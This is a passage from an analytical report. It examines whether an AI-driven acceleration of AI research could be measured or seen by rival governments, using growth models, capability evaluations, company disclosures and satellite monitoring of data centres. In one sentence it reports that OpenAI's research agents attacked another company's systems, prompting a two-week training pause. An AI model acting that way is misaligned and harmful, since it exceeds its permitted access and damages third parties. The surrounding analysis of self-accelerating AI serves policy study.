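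He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. As the table above shows, the exact value matters little at first. A hundredfold rise in labour multiplies effort by 6 if σ is 0.83 and by 10 if it is 1. A ten-thousandfold rise multiplies it by 15 and 100 respectively. Limited compute would therefore be more likely to slow an explosion in its later stages than to prevent it from starting. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a very large explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Much of this depends on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible.

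### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to assess the feedback loop without first determining σ. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing, and they call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score and is produced by the research group Epoch AI.

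They calculate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year, so doubling efficiency takes about one doubling of effort. For the loop to sustain itself, the extra 4.5 points therefore have to at least double the company's research effort, which is a gain of about 15% per point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

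They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a survey published in 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than tenfold.

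Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, puts the self-reported gains at about fourfold in Anthropic's survey and twofold in another, and urges great caution about both figures. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. People may overrate how much a tool helps them, and when employees work faster, research speeds up by less if the experiments still take as long.

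But the latest few points can be much higher than the average over all 16, and Cunningham and colleagues think the returns are rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The model from Cunningham and colleagues is consistent with a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

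The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that software efficiency triples every year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Across the 80% range, it runs from about 4% to 24%. But if research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's hundredfold figure might suggest, the same software progress implies lower returns and a higher threshold.

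An acceleration could also stop after a while. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that step's compute to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Tests on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, show signs of such limits. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer.

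Progress might also accelerate only in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. That would matter less for economic growth than a general acceleration, but it might not reassure a rival whose main fear is an attack on its computer networks.

### Better AI and cheaper AI

Most of these models treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Taken literally, this means that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this problem by separating progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (how much of that work it does per unit of compute).

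A software-driven explosion needs both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less computing power, but the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks and gains no additional artificial researchers.

Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how research work divides between short and long tasks, each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. After excluding the growth that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, well above the 1 needed for progress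 to accelerate. The returns on efficiency are much closer to that threshold, at 1.07. Doubling the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress accelerates only if the gain is at least twofold.

Both figures are highly uncertain. Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and an explosion followed in 49% of cases. That share depends on how accurate the ranges are, so it is not a forecast of the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion followed in none of the fifth of cases where progress was slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

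This model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the 49% is not evidence about whether compute would be a bottleneck. Including a compute bottleneck would lower the figure. Tadepalli also leaves out AI systems with better research judgement than any human, and the full automation of research. Either could raise the figure.

### What ceiling a rival could rely on

A rival cannot predict the size of a jump from any of these thresholds. With returns of 1.07, progress in Tadepalli's model would accelerate without limit, but very gradually at first. In the long-run version of the model, a tenfold increase in total research would raise the growth rate by only about 17%. A state whose returns are below 1 could still make a large jump when it first puts many thousands of capable agents to work, even if progress then slowed. A rival with a year to respond would care more about the size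 of that first jump than about what happens in the long run.

Whitfill and Wu's equation can give a rough idea of how far research could accelerate without new chips. Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0, so the returns to research are exactly 1, and software progress starts at threefold a year. Then suppose a state gains unlimited artificial labour overnight but no more research compute.

| σ | Highest possible research effort (today = 1) | Most that efficiency could grow in a year |
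|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 | 7 times |
| 0.83 | 32 | 36 times |
| 0.87 | 102 | 113 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

If a rival knew that σ was 0.5, a verified count of research chips would be very reassuring, because efficiency could hardly grow faster than it does now. At 0.83 there is still a ceiling, but it is higher than the thirtyfold growth in the earlier illustration. Economists' estimates of σ for other industries include both values. The ceiling also depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If φ were 0.5 instead of 0, the ceiling of 36 times would rise to about 350.

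These ceilings assume that better algorithms do not reduce the compute an experiment needs. If Davidson is right that they do, research effort can keep rising on the same chips. In the simplest case, where the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as algorithms improve, the ceiling for a σ of 0.5 rises from 3.2 times to 9 times, and the ceiling for 0.71 rises from 7 times to about 500 times. A fixed number of chips is therefore a dependable limit only if researchers have to test new ideas at close to full size, even as algorithms improve.

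The size of training runs may impose a separate limit, because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In one comparison Ho describes, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times the compute. A state that could not enlarge its training runs might discover better algorithms of this kind and gain little from them. Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying on this limit, because developers may have found methods that suit large runs as a result of their runs growing. With fixed compute, they might look for methods that suit small runs. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

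In this model, every ceiling also rises in proportion to research compute, so a rival would have to account for any chips a company could switch to research from other work.

Only AI companies could accurately measure most of the quantities that determine how far research could accelerate without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute companies spend on running AI systems for research, and they propose a list of figures for companies to publish. Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring how much compute limits discovery by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. They also suggest checking how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but testing this at the frontier would take as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

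## How much AI research AI systems already do

The growth models require figures for how much AI research AI systems can do, and a worried government would want the same figures. Outsiders have tested the AI models they can access, and since June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have also published numbers about their own research. AI systems are very good at the engineering but much weaker at directing research. The evidence is mixed on whether they have already sped up AI research.

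### Tests of single tasks

METR measures the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

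Long time horizons are hard to measure. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The model could already do most of the test tasks, and METR had guessed how long people would take on many of the longest ones. The new tasks help more with the shortage of hard tasks than with the guessed completion times.

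### Tests of whole projects

AI systems have done much worse when given an entire research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so it could not have memorised the answers or looked them up. For each project, the agent had six days, full internet access, chips for experiments and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The researchers then asked the papers' authors to grade each result as they would a submission to a leading conference.

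The authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers rejected the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and continued in the same direction, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

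Two projects are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly every failure when it was run on one of the questions. Neither that model nor Opus 4.8 is among the best now available.

A larger test supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) covers 456 attempts based on 152 papers that the AI conference ICLR had selected for oral presentation. The systems often failed to reach the key decisions the human researchers had made. But research questions often have more than one good approach, so a different decision may be just as sound.

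Newer models have trouble with judgement too. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That month, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that top its capability index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

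### Why the tests disagree

AI systems have improved unevenly, partly because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a program can tell success from failure, as in most coding and mathematics. These tasks are also the easiest to turn into tests, so benchmarks tend to measure the work in which AI systems have improved most.

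The rest of the explanation may be that a whole project involves many decisions that depend on one another. In an invented example where a project takes ten sound decisions in a row, a system that gets each one right 80% of the time would complete 11% of projects, and one that does so 95% of the time would complete 60%.

A rival government should worry that a modest improvement in each decision could take AI systems from failing nearly all projects to finishing most of them. Poor results on whole projects today are therefore weak evidence of how well these systems will do next year.

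Better automated reviewers could help AI systems improve their research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues found that automated reviewers raised many of the same faults as human experts. This is weak evidence, because both papers under review were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as perceptive. If such reviews were reliable, developers could use them as a reward in training, so that research judgement could be trained with automatic feedback, as coding is. It is also unclear what the reviewers should learn from. When Anthropic built a benchmark for judging research proposals, it included only cases where experienced researchers agree, because other cases may have no clear right answer.

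Nobody knows how much any of this slows a frontier company. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of AI development needs open-ended research. Some of it may only require raising or lowering a well-defined number, which AI systems already do well.

### What companies have published about themselves

Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude now writes much of the company's code, while engineers direct and review the work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

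*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown a lot. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

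In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. This one had figures for success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets them out:

| Research tasks | Estimated share agents completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% in March, 35% in October |
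| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so the rise does not measure the agents' improvement alone. It understates that improvement if people now delegate harder work, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit the agents.

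These rates are far below what METR's horizon might suggest. The best public models complete half of METR's tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of tasks that take a person two to four hours. The comparison is rough because the two organisations used different tasks and perhaps different models. One plausible reason is that real research requests are vaguer than test questions and depend on a large private codebase. A government that took the METR figure as a description of work inside OpenAI would probably overestimate how much the company had automated.

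OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The researchers were guessing about a hypothetical, but their answer is a useful check on the figure of 3.1 agent-days because it suggests that a day of agent running time is worth much less than a day of a researcher's work.

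The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Some of the increase may reflect a switch to more expensive models.

### The pretraining loss record

Use of agents is an input. For a rival, the more important question is whether the models are improving faster. In November, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), the loss is

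L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e^L, so a model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

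A seven times faster fall in loss does not mean AI progress is seven times faster. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and is not reflected in the loss.

There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the break. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a discussion thread on the website LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep stretch reflects accumulated human work and unused capacity for bigger training runs, and it should flatten once these are used up, whereas an acceleration driven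 by AI research agents should continue. Loss figures for 2027, which do not exist yet, will help distinguish the two explanations.

### Whether progress has already sped up

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI progress comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal training data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI systems probably accounted for most of the speedup.

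The change appears at different times on other measures. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, split the Epoch Capabilities Index by company and found two distinct breaks.

| Measure | When it sped up | New pace compared with old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model from any company | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2 times |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's models only | Late 2025 | About 2 times |
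| METR's assessment of Anthropic, including unreleased models | October 2025 | About 2 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | About 7 times |

The 2024 break came mainly from OpenAI and coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain it. Nostalgebraist therefore suspects that the same advance in reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's break a year later, and that agents doing research had little to do with it. The field's best models are not improving at four times the original rate, as they should be if the whole field had sped up twice.

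This is a serious objection to reading Anthropic's public scores as a sign of self-improvement. It weakens METR's conclusion less, because that conclusion rests partly on internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. It also cannot explain OpenAI's loss record, since reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss. A sceptic therefore has to combine it with the catch-up explanation and suppose that two companies sped up within six months of each other for separate, unremarkable reasons, which is quite possible.

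If OpenAI's loss record reflects a large and general acceleration, the index should show a matching break in 2026, but it does not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers tentatively attributed the gap to differences in how much models benefit from producing more text while they work on a problem. A model could therefore be much better at prediction and still score close to the old trend.

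Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, and warned that AI may have improved less at work whose answers are harder to check. Overall, the evidence suggests that a real acceleration since late 2025 is likely, at least in those two fields, but how much of it AI systems caused is much less certain.

### How a rival government would read the figures

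The great advantage of tests on public models is that a government can repeat some of them itself, but it cannot test the models it fears most. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing a steady pace with a single jump when the company introduced its Mythos models. Adding the unreleased models makes that reading hard to sustain. A reanalysis of METR's chart in dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, softens this point by showing that the data also fit a jump followed by growth 1.6 times as fast as before, and that two of the unreleased models were only about three weeks of progress ahead of the public ones. A lead that short would reassure a rival if it could be sure that no better models were being held back.

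The companies' own figures cover internal work, but the companies choose what to count and what to publish. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a small staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk.

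METR's later assessment of Anthropic comes closer to what a rival would want, because an outside body examined the internal data. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and say which findings depended on it, so readers at least know where the gaps are. An official in Beijing would still have to trust an American organisation's summary of an American company's confidential information. Coe and Vaynman describe this difficulty, in which the most convincing evidence is also the most useful to a competitor.

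The break in the loss record dates to February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the record until November. In the earlier illustration of two states with identical chips, nine months was long enough for the faster state to reach 5.6 times the effective compute of the slower. A rival that relied on publication would have learned of the change after most of its time to respond had gone. Forecasts are a poor substitute for publication. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, and by early March she considered it much too conservative.

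OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that releasing the loss record would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but justified it by saying that shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Within two weeks, on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), while warning that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Confidence-building is supposed to work this way, with one disclosure prompting another, but both companies are American and neither was addressing a foreign government.

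A loss curve shows a rate of progress and reveals little about the methods behind it, as a useful declaration would. But loss alone does not show how much compute each model took, so a rival cannot tell whether progress came from a better algorithm or a bigger training run. The rival also cannot repeat the measurement, because it was made on OpenAI's private code.

The larger problem with such reports as reassurance is that honest news of research speeding up gives a nervous rival more reason to worry. Companies also have commercial reasons to look fast. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in the same month that METR's assessment appeared. Press coverage can magnify the effect. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described OpenAI's 3.1 days of agent effort as more than three days of research "output". It also reported that several teams had stopped holding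 help sessions because agents had taken over the work, while OpenAI had mentioned only one.

OpenAI's less flattering disclosures are more credible, because a company that only wanted to impress would have left them out. OpenAI reported that its agents completed only a quarter of serving-code tasks unaided, that more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, and that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. A rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's research still needed people in the autumn of 2026. Publication also makes it a little less likely that the company is hiding a decision to automate, the situation in which Debs and Monteiro expect preventive attacks.

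For now, the figures are more useful as a warning than as reassurance. They would reassure a rival more if companies committed to what they would measure and when they would publish before knowing whether the results would be awkward. OpenAI has called for compulsory reporting but gave no date for its own next update. If the figures stopped appearing in the spring of 2027, a foreign government could not tell whether capabilities had jumped or publication policy had changed.

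## Whether an acceleration would be visible from outside

A government that distrusts its rival's published figures can do its own monitoring with satellites, signals intelligence and other methods that don't require the rival's help. Arms control negotiators call these national technical means. These methods are very good at finding large data centres but reveal much less about what the chips inside are doing, and an acceleration in AI research could begin with a change in how those chips are used.

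### What satellite images reveal at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity from commercial satellite images and public documents. The site has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably do not contain powerful AI chips, which produce far more heat than ordinary servers.

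The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. From the type, size and number of cooling units, Cottier and Bye calculated that the buildings could shed enough heat to run 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the four buildings seemed to be in use. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans have coloured "ghosts", which indicate that they were turning.

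None of the images shows a chip, so Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from figures for Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips went into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for comparing AI hardware. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world, has about 14 times the computing capacity of the central estimate.

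The estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger has only about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2, even at the top of the range. But the range is so wide that the number of chips could double and still fall within it.

Repeated images also show how fast a site is growing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the land clearing to October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, with computing capacity equivalent to 19,000 H100s. The site's capacity reached 41,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Another building was under construction that month. Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028, partly because earlier buildings took about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation. A rival can therefore see new capacity being built long before it is usable.

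However, a single site holds only a small share of Huawei's 910C chips, of which the company had sold about 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye think only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If each of those held as many 910Cs as Horinger, about two thirds of the chips would still be outside these three sites.

Satellite images can also expose false claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a company's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. In April 2025 the company declared the steel structures complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The study concludes that satellites are better at tracking construction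 than continuing activity, because a finished data centre changes little on the outside. Smaller centres in existing buildings may have no recognisable features, and some cooling equipment is indoors.

### Power, chips, people and published work

The power supply limits how many chips a site can run. At the first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one new substation. The Federation of American Scientists' study inferred a similar figure for a second substation of about the same size, and the utility's later plans broadly confirmed it. Estimates from the site's cooling equipment were much rougher, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

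Chip production shows how fast a country's total stock of compute can grow. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply chip performance by production volume and put Huawei's output of compute at roughly 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's main constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, a component that feeds data to AI chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. An American analyst can therefore be fairly confident that China will not suddenly overtake the United States by making its own chips.

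Hiring is a weaker sign of acceleration because running more research agents requires no hiring. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that intelligence agencies could look for hiring in financial records. Probably tens of thousands of people at most can advance frontier AI, so a large recruitment drive would be hard to hide. But Scher warns that automated researchers are much harder to detect than human ones.

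Companies used to publish a great deal about how they built their models. In 2020, OpenAI described the architecture and training of its GPT-3 model in detail. Such disclosure has since become minimal, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. An American company that made a breakthrough and published nothing would therefore not stand out. Leading Chinese companies more often release models that anyone can download and examine, which makes their progress easier to follow.

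| Sign | Stock | Rate | Change of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and cooling | Approximate computing capacity | Growth in capacity, from repeated images | No |
| Power supply | Upper limit on the chips a site can run | Growth in that limit | No |
| Chip production and sales | Total chips made or bought | Growth in the total | No |
| Hiring | Size of the human workforce | Growth in human effort | Occasionally, from the jobs advertised |
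| Published research | Known methods | Past pace of discovery | Occasionally, from new topics or sudden silence |
| Released models | Capability of public systems | Past progress, from a series of models | Only indirectly |

### Whether a takeoff would need visible amounts of compute

Arguably, these signs would be enough. If the most valuable discoveries work only in very large training runs, a state could not accelerate far without more chips, and its rivals would see it building data centers to house them.

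The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured how much compute one method saves compared with another, and whether the saving changes with the size of the training run. Suppose that the part of a model's error that training can remove falls with compute C as a × C^(−α) under an old method and b × C^(−β) under a new one. For a run that uses C under the old method, the new one reaches the same result with a fraction of the compute. The saving is

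C / C_new = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every size. If α is three quarters of β, the saving grows with the fourth root of compute. A method that halves the compute needed for a small test would then reduce it by a factor of 20 for a run 10,000 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of two designs, the LSTM and the transformer, which replaced it after 2017 and underlies today's systems. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly poor score and 29 times less to reach a better one. Most of the other improvements they tested saved less than half the compute, and those introduced after 2017 had almost the same effect at every size.

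They then extrapolated to the training budgets of notable models in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since the LSTM. Counted in doublings, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and Chinchilla, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The benefits of both depend on scale. At small budgets, all the known improvements together yielded less than a hundredfold gain.

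On this evidence, limits on compute could stop researchers from finding important methods as well as from using them. A method might look worse than the existing one in a small test and better in a large run. The rule that Chinchilla replaced was wrong partly because its developers relied on small models.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides contrary evidence. It catalogues 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimates the compute used to develop each. Limiting researchers to the equivalent of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter took negligible compute to develop, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without a full training run. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s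 in the world.

Both studies have important gaps. The largest model in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. Their work also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much recent progress. Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers. He omits failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that a method works at scale, so his figures understate how much computing power the researchers used. But the researchers might also have managed with less if chips had been scarce.

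The transformer shows how both findings can be true. Its inventors trained their models on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. The enormous gains came later, when companies used the design in very large training runs. A satellite could have spotted the data centres used for those runs, but not the original research.

This would reassure a rival facing a state that has no large data centres, but it offers little comfort about the United States or China, which already have them. Experiments are also becoming larger. Barnett finds that the hardware used for each innovation has roughly doubled every year, and on that trend the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is about 1% of Horinger's present capacity, far too little to show up in an outside estimate of the site.

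### Moving existing chips to research

The hardest acceleration to see is one that uses chips already in place. A data centre that switches from answering customers' questions to running research agents keeps the same roof, substations and cooling towers, and it still produces heat. The vapour and turning fans at Horinger are evidence that machines are working, but they don't show whether the machines are serving customers or doing research.

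A company can increase its research compute without taking chips away from its customers. Horinger's capacity roughly doubled between May and August 2026. If its operator had been using a tenth of the original chips for research and then gave research all the new ones, research compute would have risen almost elevenfold in three months, with no loss to customers. Satellite analysts would have seen only the expected opening of a new building.

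Taking chips from customers might leave more evidence. Responses could slow, prices could rise, or the company could tighten its usage limits. A foreign government could monitor all of these with an ordinary subscription. But the same things happen when a product becomes unexpectedly popular or a new data centre opens late.

A company can also accelerate its research without reassigning any chips, by giving its research agents a better model. Outsiders cannot observe how much a shortage of experiments would then hold the research back.

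### Computing rented abroad

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a data centre's location does not reveal who uses its chips, because cloud customers can use them remotely. The owner may not be the user either. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the first Colossus data centre, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division. An analyst in Beijing who credited that capacity to its owner would overestimate the computing power available to SpaceX and underestimate Anthropic's.

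Washington's main uncertainty is how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts it at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and satellite images of China would not show any of this rented compute.

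Estimates like these are uncertain because the cloud providers hold the evidence. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much compute it rents. If cloud companies track that amount, they do not publish it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this compute unless providers have to identify their customers.

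A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule restricts access, but licence applications could also give American officials some of the customer information they lack. If Chinese companies respond by moving work to domestic data centres, however, officials could end up with less information, because they can count the buildings there but have no right to see the customer records.

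A company can also expand rented compute quickly. Building a data centre gives rivals a year or two of warning, but a company that rents spare capacity could start using it as soon as the provider agrees.

### Gains from distillation and theft

A state could also make a jump by copying another model. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities without the research that produced them. A state that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model itself.

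Neither route requires building a new data centre first. A state that stole a capable research agent could run it on chips it already had, and the number of chips would limit only how many copies it could run. The first evidence would probably be an unusual pattern of queries or a security breach in the victim's records. A third country might see nothing until the copied abilities appeared in a product or an attack.

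Good security would make theft less likely, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that companies can keep out the most capable states. They argue that trying could take years and drive away foreign researchers whom American companies depend on. The Institute for Progress is more hopeful. It wants US agencies to develop guidelines for protecting weights, test them in a government facility, and help companies resist distillation.

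A thief can catch up with the leader but cannot get ahead by copying alone. The leader knows how good its best model is, so it can estimate the largest jump that theft could give a rival. It cannot estimate what the rival might then achieve by using the stolen model for research. That later progress would be an ordinary case of automated research on existing chips.

### The dispute over observability

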